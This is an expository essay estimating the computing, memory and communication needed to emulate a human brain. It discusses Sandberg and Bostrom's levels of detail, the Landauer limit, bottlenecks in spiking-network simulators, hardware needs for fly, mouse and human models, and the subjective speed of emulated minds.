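The original Hodgkin–Huxley equations cover only a few kinds of ion channel. Real neurons can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types, and a model needs extra equations for each current. Channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so detailed models take 10,000 steps per simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a model that followed individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter, and would need more computing by the same factor.

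### Chemical signals, glia and direct electrical links

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Many are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008. They expected researchers to discover about 50 more chemical messengers, because the human genome contains many receptors that nobody had yet matched to a chemical. Neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include all of them.

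The arithmetic for this may be manageable, because the chemicals spread slowly. One release of dopamine can have an effect up to 20 micrometres away, and half of it is gone after 100 milliseconds. Suppose a model divides the brain's 1.4 litres into cubes 10 micrometres wide, which makes 1.4 × 10^12 cubes. If it follows 200 chemicals in each cube, at 10 FLOP per chemical and 100 updates per second, it needs

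1.4 × 10^12 × 200 × 10 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is three times the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can track neuromodulators in only a small part of a brain at once and mostly leave them out of their models.

Glia might also carry signals. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glial cells, which can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. A human brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, nearly as many as its neurons, so modelling each in the same detail as a neuron would roughly double the computing needed. Glia would probably add less than that, because their calcium levels change over seconds and a model could update them much less often than neurons.

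Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly, so that current flows between them whenever their voltages differ. A model has to calculate this current at every time step, not only when a neuron spikes. Finding the voltage difference, multiplying it by the junction's conductance, and adjusting both cells takes about 4 FLOP. At 1,000 steps per second, 10^12 gap junctions, or ten for every neuron, would need 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. There may be far fewer, since Sandberg and Bostrom describe gap junctions as fairly rare in mammals, though they do occur in the retina and parts of the brainstem.

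Neurons can also affect their neighbours through the electric fields they produce. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that calculating these fields everywhere would take about as much computing as a compartment model of every cell. But the fluid between cells and the insulation around many axons probably confine the effect to a few places, such as the olfactory system.

### Memory in molecules

Earlier activity can change how easily a synapse strengthens or weakens, so two synapses with the same weight can respond differently to the same experience. Some of the brain's memory may therefore be in the chemical state of its synapses, which a single number can't represent. One database lists about 3,000 human proteins related to synapses, and biologists have linked about 200 kinds of molecule to plasticity. Lasting changes in synapses also require neurons to switch genes on and off.

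Some published models of a synapse's chemistry include 30 or more substances. At 10 FLOP per substance, updating 10^15 such synapses every millisecond would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Updating them once per second would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla describes several kinds of chemical computation in synapses as taking seconds, which supports the lower estimate. But some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, even when the spikes are only a few milliseconds apart. A model could handle this with extra calculations when a spike arrives, without updating everything else every millisecond. Bhalla suggested that each neuron performs about a million chemical computations per second, which comes to 10^17 per second for the whole brain.

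In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard went much further and argued that each protein molecule might count as a processor. Carlsmith gives Thagard's total as 10^21 calculations per second, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it as 10^23. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, called Thagard's view "a strong claim, to say the least". He pointed out that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, and that transcribing speech must take much more than a hundred-billionth of a brain.

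### The 2008 ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of simulated elements by the FLOP needed to update one element and by the number of updates per second. The coarsest level with an estimate is a population model, which follows the average activity of groups of neurons. It has 10^13 connections, each requiring 1 FLOP a hundred times per second, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s.

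| Level of detail | Things simulated | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (voltages and currents) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
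| Proteome (proteins) | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

They also listed a quantum level but gave no FLOP/s for it.

Two of the totals look wrong. As Carlsmith noticed, the numbers for a spiking network multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The electrophysiology figure is probably too high. The table in the roadmap gives 10^3 FLOP for simulating one compartment for a millisecond, but the calculation multiplies this by 10,000 steps per second, as if it covered only a tenth of a millisecond. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds instead gives 10^21, the same as the compartment calculation above. With both corrections, simulating electrophysiology takes 100 times as much computing as simulating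 a spiking network, not 10,000 times.

The metabolome figure also rests on the doubtful assumption that a model would have to update every small molecule's concentration 10,000 times per second. Sandberg and Bostrom write elsewhere that the body's small molecules mostly change over a second or longer. If most of those inside neurons do too, ten updates per second would be enough, and the figure would fall from 10^25 to 10^22. They call all their estimates order-of-magnitude figures and "quite debatable".

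The ladder estimates how much computing each level needs but doesn't settle which level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom asked the people at a two-day workshop on brain emulation in Oxford in May 2007. Most expected the required level to lie between a spiking network and the metabolome, which the published figures put at 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need some details of protein complexes, and that later ones could mostly do without them.

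This was an informal poll of a small group, and Carlsmith warns of strong selection effects. The participants included Ralph Merkle, who had already published an estimate of the brain's computing power. A neuroscientist who thought emulation hopeless would have had little reason to come. The question was also about emulation, so the answers aren't estimates of how much computing a task-matching system needs.

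Carlsmith reports two estimates from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulations of rat cortex. In 2012 a journalist quoted Markram as saying that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would take 10^18 operations per second. In a 2018 video he put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The second simulation is much more ambitious, so he didn't necessarily change his mind. But his molecular figure is more than ten trillion times smaller than Sandberg and Bostrom's for single molecules. "Molecular" can mean following concentrations, the states of proteins or every molecule's movements, so an estimate is of little use unless its author says which.

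### A ceiling set by heat

Physics limits how much of this detail the brain could be using to compute. Landauer's principle, which sets the limit, comes from a 1961 argument by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. A stored bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it leaves it in one known state, whatever it was before, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means at least kT ln 2 of heat. Body temperature is about 310 degrees above absolute zero, so each erased bit releases at least

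1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this figure gives the ceiling:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The same limit applies to any irreversible bit operation, meaning one whose input you can't work out from its output.

Sandberg published a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22. He gave the right formula but used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value. The base-10 logarithm of 2 gives this result, so he probably used it instead of the natural logarithm. Two later works support the lower ceiling. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit at a slightly lower temperature, 300 kelvin. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives about 3 × 10^21 bits per second for a brain using 10 watts, or about 6 ×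 10^21 at 20 watts.

Carlsmith put the next step of the argument to the physicist Jared Kaplan in a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded. If the brain erases fewer than 10^22 bits per second, a machine is unlikely to need more than 10^22 FLOP/s to do the same tasks. A FLOP handles numbers many bits long, so it should be able to do at least as much as erasing one bit does.

The ceiling covers only the computing that the brain itself does, and simulating the brain's chemistry can take far more. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane's path, even though the hurricane does no arithmetic. Similarly, the molecules in a neuron move without using energy to compute their motion, but a computer simulating them has to calculate every step. Simulation could therefore require the 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP/s in the upper levels of the 2008 ladder, even though the brain can't be doing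 that much computing. An emulation might need that much if the brain lacks scale separation, but a task-matching system never would if the heat argument is right.

A simulation can exceed the ceiling even without tracking molecules. The ceiling allows about 8 million erasures per synapse per second, assuming 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. A Hodgkin–Huxley model of one compartment takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, or nearly 10 million erasures per second if each operation erases eight bits. A perfectly efficient computer running one such compartment for every synapse would therefore need more power than the brain uses. Sandberg made a similar comparison, with his higher ceiling, and concluded that synapses are fairly efficient computers. But a synapse may not need to do anything as complicated as solving the equations that describe it.

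The ceiling might not apply to a few of the cell's chemical reactions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, suggests that reactions close to equilibrium could help the brain compute while releasing less heat than the usual minimum. The reactions that keep conditions inside a cell steady are one candidate. He thought nobody knew enough about the brain to say whether this happens.

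### Keeping cells alive and averaging out

The main reply to the case for more detail is that most of a brain cell's chemistry serves purposes other than computing. Neurons have to make proteins, repair membranes and get rid of waste, as other cells do. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, expects the brain to compute far less than the Landauer ceiling allows, partly because the vast majority of the physical activity in its cells has nothing to do with computing.

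Sandberg tried to estimate how far below the ceiling the brain might be. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf had found that a network of simple model neurons loses about one bit of information about its earlier state per neuron per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, nearly 11 powers of ten below the ceiling. This is weak evidence against the cell-biology view, because the model neurons had no internal chemistry, where more information could have been lost.

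Details that do affect a neuron's signals may still average out. Dendritic spines contain so few molecules of some chemicals that chance collisions cause large fluctuations, and chemical switches that would be stable in a larger volume can flip at random. A memory that depended on the exact state of a few loose molecules wouldn't last, so synapses probably store information in larger groups of molecules or hold the molecules in place. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model might need only the statistics of these groups. They also note that many of the 200 molecules involved in plasticity may be backups for one another, serving a few basic functions such as starting a change and maintaining it.

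People have also recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity, so their memories and personalities can't have depended on keeping every spike and short-lived chemical signal going. Molecules that stay in place at the synapse could still have stored those memories and personalities.

The reply works best against the claim that a model must follow every molecule. It works much less well against the claim that a model must include dendrites, because their spikes, which are large electrical signals, can change what a neuron sends to other cells. Slow-acting chemicals can matter too, though a model can update them less often. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought that evolution had probably built brains by recombining simple neurons, since human neurons look much like those of very simple animals. De Schutter thinks researchers will have to understand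 the detailed mechanisms before they can know what to leave out. Until they understand them, Stephen Larson, who works on a computer model of a worm, advises planning for the highest plausible computing requirement.

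## The view that memory and communication set the limit

Arithmetic may be the wrong measure of a brain-scale machine, because a synaptic event can take as little as one addition. Before doing the addition, a computer has to find the synapse's weight among trillions of others, and it may also have to send the spike to another processor. Both steps usually take much longer than the addition. On this view, the important measures are how much data a machine can store, how fast it can read that data, and how quickly its processors can exchange messages.

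In a brain simulation, the targets of a neuron's spikes are scattered across the computer's memory. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), a study of the widely used simulator NEST, describes the memory locations it accesses as essentially random. Processors normally save time by keeping data they are likely to need next in a small, fast memory called a cache, but this works badly when the next access is unpredictable. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that modelled 86 billion simple neurons on the LineShine supercomputer and sustained about 1% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed.

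### Storing the synapses

To store a synapse, a computer has to record at least which neuron it leads to and how strong it is. Four bytes, or 32 bits, could hold an 8-bit weight and a 24-bit address, which is enough to pick out one of 17 million neurons on the same chip. Sixteen bytes would leave room for a more precise weight, the time a spike takes to arrive, and some variables for learning. For 10^14 synapses, the memory needed is

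10^14 × 4 to 16 bytes = 400 to 1,600 terabytes.

Just storing 10^14 synapses would take between 1,400 and 5,600 Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, and 10^15 synapses would take ten times as many. By comparison, ten of the much older V100s could in theory reach Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

Existing software needs more chips than this. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte graphics chip (GPU). At that density, 10^14 synapses would take about 40,000 chips. They found that peak memory use in very large models depends mainly on the number of connections and hardly at all on the neurons' own variables.

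A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^15 bytes of memory has one byte for each FLOP/s. Supercomputers have been moving away from this ratio. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, Japan's Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s in 2004, and the American machine El Capitan has about a three-hundredth. El Capitan's 5,400 terabytes of memory could hold 10^14 synapses three times over at 16 bytes each, but its arithmetic speed is more than a thousand times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain needs a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic because a typical synapse has to keep its weight all the time but receives spikes only rarely.

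### Regenerating connections from a seed

A simulator can avoid storing most of the synapses if it doesn't matter exactly which neurons connect. Builders of large models often specify only statistics, such as the chance that a neuron in one group connects to a neuron in another. The computer then picks the connections with a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. So the program can discard the connections and generate them again each time a neuron fires.

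CerebroSim does this with a seed that depends partly on which neuron fired, so every spike from that neuron recreates the same targets, weights and delays. Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model covering 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. They report that this hardly affected the running time. The method saves memory by doing more arithmetic, which is worthwhile on a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle.

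Regenerating weights from a seed stops working once synapses learn, because the seed can reproduce a synapse's starting weight but not its weight after a year of experience. CerebroSim avoids this problem because its synapses never change. A learning model could still regenerate each synapse's target and store only the current weights. At five bits per weight, the highest published estimate, that would take about 60 terabytes. But real synapses also appear and disappear, so the targets change too, and most learning rules need extra stored variables. An emulation of a particular brain couldn't use the method even at the start, because its connections would come from a map of that brain, which no short formula would reproduce.

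### Reading the synapses in time

At Carlsmith's firing rates, 10^14 synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes per second. Multiplying events by bytes gives the memory bandwidth:

10^13 events × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^13 bytes per second

10^14 events × 16 bytes = 1.6 × 10^15 bytes per second.

One LineShine processor can read its fastest memory at about 4 × 10^12 bytes per second, so 10 to 400 processors would have enough bandwidth. That is far fewer than would be needed to store the synapses. But this assumes that the machine reads only the bytes it needs, and only when a spike arrives.

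Processors read memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, so fetching a single 4-byte synapse wastes most of the block. Simulators reduce the waste by storing all of a neuron's synapses side by side, but this helps less as the machine grows. If a neuron has 10,000 outgoing synapses and the model runs on 100 processors, each processor holds about 100 of them. If it runs on 100,000 processors, most hold none and the rest usually hold one. The program must also update the receiving neuron's input, which is stored elsewhere in memory. If every event takes two 64-byte blocks, 10^14 events per second need 1.28 × 10^16 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 3,200 LineShine processors.

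The bandwidth needed is much higher if the program updates every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, it would be 4 × 10^17 to 1.6 × 10^18 bytes per second, which is what 100,000 to 400,000 LineShine processors can read. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such simulations typically use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would need ten times as much bandwidth. An event-driven program avoids this by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut computing by a couple of orders of magnitude. The savings are smaller for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, and for networks so active that tracking the events adds a lot of work.

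Whether memory or arithmetic sets the limit depends on how much arithmetic each event needs. A LineShine processor can do about 15 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so it could do 240 FLOP while reading a 16-byte synapse. At Carlsmith's highest allowance for the signal itself, 100 FLOP, the arithmetic units would be idle more than half the time. If an event takes 10,000 FLOP, as it might if dendrites and cell chemistry matter, arithmetic becomes the limit. The case for memory as the limit is therefore strongest for simple model neurons, though it may still apply to some detailed ones. A 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and the delay in sending messages were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron it covered, including those with several compartments.

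### Exchanging spikes in time

A large model has to run on many processors, and each one needs spikes from the others to compute what its own neurons do next. How often they have to exchange spikes depends on the shortest signal delay in the model. If a spike always takes at least one millisecond to reach a neuron on another processor, each processor can simulate a millisecond by itself, because no spike sent from elsewhere in that time will arrive before it ends.

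The number of exchanges per simulated second is one divided by the shortest delay in seconds, so a delay of 1 millisecond means 1,000 exchanges and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds means 10,000. The delay can't be shorter than the time step, so the time step sets an upper limit on the number of exchanges. For the model to run in real time, the processors have to finish each round of calculations and messages within the shortest delay.

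A message on LineShine takes about a microsecond to cross one link, so a single message would easily arrive in time. But in Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model, each running copy of the program has to send spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. Sending that many messages one after another, at a microsecond each, would take 19 milliseconds. The machine can send many at once, but the average message is only 357 bytes, and the links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. If full speed requires 8-kilobyte messages, a 357-byte message uses about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Some brain regions also fire much more than others, and the other processors have to wait for the ones simulating those regions.

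More processors provide more memory and bandwidth, but they don't make messages travel faster, and they divide the same spikes among more, smaller messages. This limits how fast a model can run, but a model running 100 times slower than real time can still go through the same states as one running in real time. That speed may be enough for a neuroscientist studying a few seconds of activity, but not for a machine that has to hold a conversation or control a body.

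### Measuring the brain in traversed edges

AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. Grace (2015) summarised the idea in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains it in detail. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the score in a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The computer builds a large random network, starts at one point, and follows the connections, or edges, outwards to all the points it can reach.

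A brain can't take this test, so AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The brain's TEPS estimate is the number of synaptic events again, with slightly different inputs, so it isn't an independent check on that number. But it lets us compare the brain with real computers on how fast they move data. The best computer in November 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range.

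AI Impacts had two main reasons for measuring communication. Spikes are easier to count than whatever calculations the brain does, and communication may be what limits the brain. AI Impacts roughly estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy to send signals, and the brain would probably have evolved to use that energy for something else if communication were unimportant.

The comparison assumes that following an edge is equivalent to delivering a spike, and it ignores communication inside neurons. The test network also has far fewer connections per point, with an average of 32, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, because the time to search a network depends mostly on the total number of edges. The brain may be easier to handle than a random network if more of its connections are local.

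AI Impacts also converted its estimate of the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s. The median ratio across eight supercomputers it compared was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The conversion assumes that brains have the same ratio as these computers, which AI Impacts says it has not investigated.

A good reason to doubt this estimate is that the ratio implies about 530 FLOP for every traversed edge, more than five times Carlsmith's highest allowance for a spike's effect at a synapse. The ratio comes from how engineers balanced those eight machines, not from anything about neurons. The result is better read as the size of an ordinary supercomputer of that period that could move signals as fast as a brain, even if much of its arithmetic capacity went unused.

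### Hardware for a fly, a mouse and a person

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two kinds of brain model, neither of which includes long-term plasticity. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade over time. The more detailed one has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use.

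They put the memory for each mouse neuron, including its synapses, at 15 to 30 kilobytes, so one 288-gigabyte chip could hold 10 to 19 million mouse neurons. Schons's figures for mice and people in *Building Brains on a Computer* assume very simple neurons. He helped lead the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, whose finding for the fly is in the first row.

| Brain | Neurons | Memory | FLOP/s | GPUs |
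|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | fits on one GPU | within reach of one GPU | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10^15 | about 20 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | about 10^19 | about 20,000 |

The memory figure for a human brain is close to the 400 to 1,600 terabytes calculated above. The amount of arithmetic needed is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times less than Schons does, although their memory figures agree. The gap is about as large as the saving they expect from event-driven programs, so the two estimates may be based on different ways of updating synapses. Schons says a human model would run slowly even on 20,000 GPUs, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

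Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for how fast the network between chips must be. That speed depends on how engineers set up the machine and on which neurons connect to which, and nobody has an accurate map of a mouse or human brain. They assume in their estimates that the network isn't the bottleneck, but warn that it might be.

By a rough estimate, the network's raw capacity is affordable. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg, who founded an optical computing company, said networking equipment cost ten dollars per gigabit per second. If 10^14 events per second each need their own 8-byte message between chips, the network must carry 6.4 million gigabits per second. At Andregg's price, that would cost $64 million, about a tenth of what Zanichelli and colleagues give as the typical cost of a leading supercomputer. However, if the messages are so short that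 they use only 4.4% of a link's capacity, the machine would need more than twenty times as much capacity.

### Putting memory beside the processor

In most computers the processor is separate from the main memory, and every weight has to pass through the connection between them. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. A LineShine processor takes 8 milliseconds to read its 32 gigabytes of fast memory once, so it couldn't update everything there every millisecond. In a brain, each synapse stores its weight where it uses it, and all the synapses can work at once.

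A machine could do something similar with thousands of small memories, each beside its own small processor. Adding memory would then add connections to it, so bandwidth would grow with the size of the model. Data would also travel a shorter distance, which saves time and energy. This is the main argument for neuromorphic computers, and it has become stronger as processors have improved faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. At these rates, over twenty years arithmetic would become about 59,000 times faster, memory bandwidth 110 times and chip-to-chip bandwidth 29 times.

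The drawback is capacity, because the memory usually built into a processor takes up much more space per bit than ordinary memory chips. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) describes a compromise. Each small processor keeps its neurons' voltages in its own memory, because it uses them at every one-millisecond step, while the synapses are stored in a separate memory chip. When a spike arrives, the processor fetches one block containing all the synapses between the neuron that fired and its own neurons. This works well as long as spikes are rare. Putting memory beside the processor also doesn't speed up spikes that travel to another chip.

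### Moving the limit with software and faster networks

Better software can loosen the limits on communication without new chips. In CerebroSim's model, the shortest delay before a spike arrives is one time step, but the average is about 76. Feng and colleagues' program first sends the spikes that other processors need immediately, then uses the extra time to send spikes that aren't needed until later steps. It also combines small messages that are going the same way. With these changes, the simulator ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard methods of group communication.

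Processors can also carry on without waiting for every spike. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, describe a program that saves each neuron's recent states so that the simulation can run ahead. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates. If the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the mistaken spike. In a model of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 computers, the program ran up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, the simulator it was based on, and more than 22 times as fast as NEST. Most of the advantage over NEST probably came from improvements already in CORTEX.

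The brain's layout should also help. Golosio and colleagues note that many connections in the cortex reach only a few hundred micrometres and that only a limited share of neurons send signals to distant areas. A program that put neighbouring neurons on the same chip could keep many spikes off the network. The group's largest test used random connections, so it did not have this advantage. Zanichelli and colleagues also see room for better software, because engineers have spent a decade learning to train AI systems across many chips, while neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs on a large scale. Faster networks would help too, but so far networks have improved more slowly than processors or memory.

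A task-matching system might avoid much of the problem, because its designers can choose a network that suits their chips. DeepSeek's V3 also needs a lot of bandwidth for a single conversation. At one byte per parameter and 50 tokens per second, it must read about 1.85 × 10^12 bytes per second and does only two operations per byte. But an operator can run many conversations together, so the chip reads a weight once and uses it for several of them. A simulation of a single brain has only one set of signals, so it can't use one reading of a synapse for several sets. AI Impacts accepts that a machine whose architecture differs from the brain's might have different bottlenecks. The case for memory and communication as the limit is therefore much stronger for an emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's scattered connections.

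## What conscious experience would require beyond processing power

A slow brain model can go through the same states as a fast one. If those states are enough for experience, a slow machine could have experiences too. Functionalists think they are enough, because they hold that a mental state depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Other theories of consciousness require a certain kind of physical wiring, or living tissue.

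### Experienced time and outside time

If experience follows the steps of a computation, an emulation with a real-time factor of 100 would experience one year per century. Without outside contact, it would not notice the slowdown, because everything it could use to judge time, including its own neurons and any simulated clock, would slow down equally. If its operators switched the machine off for a month and restarted it from the saved state, it would remember no gap.

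Subjective speed is how much time a machine mind would experience in one hour of outside time. It equals one hour divided by the real-time factor. The first row below uses the real-time factor of the cerebellum model on the K computer.

| Real-time factor | Experienced time per outside hour | Outside time per experienced year |
|---|---|---|
| 578 | about 6 seconds | 578 years |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 100 years |
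| 1 | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 0.001 | about 42 days | just under 9 hours |

A slow emulation would have trouble interacting with the outside world. If it ran 100 times slower than real time, a three-second spoken question would last 0.03 seconds of its time, too short to hear as speech. A computer could record the question and play it back slowly, but an answer that took the emulation two seconds would reach the questioner more than three minutes later, so written messages would work better than conversation.

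A robot body is harder, because the operators can't slow gravity to match the emulation. A cup that slips off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, or 4 milliseconds of the emulation's time. In that time, a neuron could fire at most about four times. The operators could instead simulate a body and a room and slow both down with the emulation, but then they would have to compute those too.

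A mind running a thousand times faster than real time would have the opposite problem. It could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but a person talking to it at 160 words per minute would seem to take more than six minutes over each word. Laboratory experiments would seem slower by the same factor. The machine would need a thousand times as much arithmetic per second and memory bandwidth, but no more memory, because the number of synapses stays the same.

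### Fast transistors and slow neurons

According to a common argument, machine minds would easily run thousands of times faster than ours. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed 1,000 clock cycles to do the work of one spike, a chip with 10^9 cycles per second would be faster by a factor of

10^9 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

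The arithmetic is right, but it compares one part of a chip with one part of a brain. A brain's synapses all work at once, whereas a chip has far fewer arithmetic units, so each has to do many operations in turn. An Nvidia V100 goes through ten million clock cycles between two spikes of that fast neuron. But its peak speed is 10^14 FLOP/s, so if a brain needs Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip would take at least ten seconds to do what the brain does in one.

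A better estimate of subjective speed divides the speed a machine can sustain by the speed a brain needs. LineShine sustained 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG, the supercomputer test that probably resembles a brain model more closely. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, LineShine could run one 22 times faster than real time, but if a brain needs 10^18, it would run about 45 times slower than real time.

A chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a language model running on it produces text. DeepSeek's V3 generates 50 tokens per second, about a dozen times as fast as a person speaks, but a chip with 10^9 cycles per second goes through 20 million cycles for each token.

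Even with unlimited hardware, switching speed would limit how fast a mind could run, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a person takes a tenth of a second to recognise a picture. A neuron needs at least a millisecond per spike, so the brain has time for at most a hundred spikes one after another. At 1,000 cycles per step, a chip could go through that chain in a tenth of a millisecond, a thousand times faster than the brain. To run a whole mind at that speed, a machine would need enough processors to do all the parallel work at once, and fast enough communication between them. At the same energy per operation, running a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power, so even a machine as efficient as the brain would use 20 kilowatts.

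The argument shows that electronics could support very fast minds, but it gives no reason to expect that the first machine able to run a mind would run it faster than a biological brain does.

### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is also slow when measured in bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so choosing among eight such options takes 3 bits.

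They start with a task, because without one the answer depends on how finely an observer measures. A typist's fingers never move in exactly the same way twice, and a precise enough camera could record any number of bits. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key changes the text and so counts as information, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Zheng and Meister write the rate as

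I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. This remaining uncertainty is noise, and it is zero for a perfect performance.

A skilled typist copies 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, and typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The rate is therefore

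2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

To check that finger speed was not the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory studies and competitions over most of a century.

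| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these rates is ten times the lowest, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But a tenfold range is small compared with the gap Zheng and Meister want to explain. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The senses therefore take in about 100 million times as much information as a person uses.

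They also compare a whole person with a single cortical neuron, which they say transmits about 10 bits per second, at 2 bits per spike and a few spikes per second. This comparison is weaker, because the source they cite for the firing rate, Peter Lennie, estimated 0.16 spikes per second. At that rate a neuron transmits about a third of a bit per second.

Zheng and Meister answer several objections. Nobody said to have a photographic memory has beaten the ordinary champions at memory contests. If an artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight remembered the positions and styles of 1,000 buildings from a 45-minute flight, he took in about 4 bits per second.

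A more serious objection is that a single glance seems to show a whole scene in rich detail. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but they find detail wherever they look, so they feel that it was there all along. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, reply that such low figures measure attention, working memory and behaviour, which handle only a few things at a time. They think experience itself is enormously rich but people can report only small pieces of it. The measurements fit both accounts, because people have to describe what they saw through the same slow channel.

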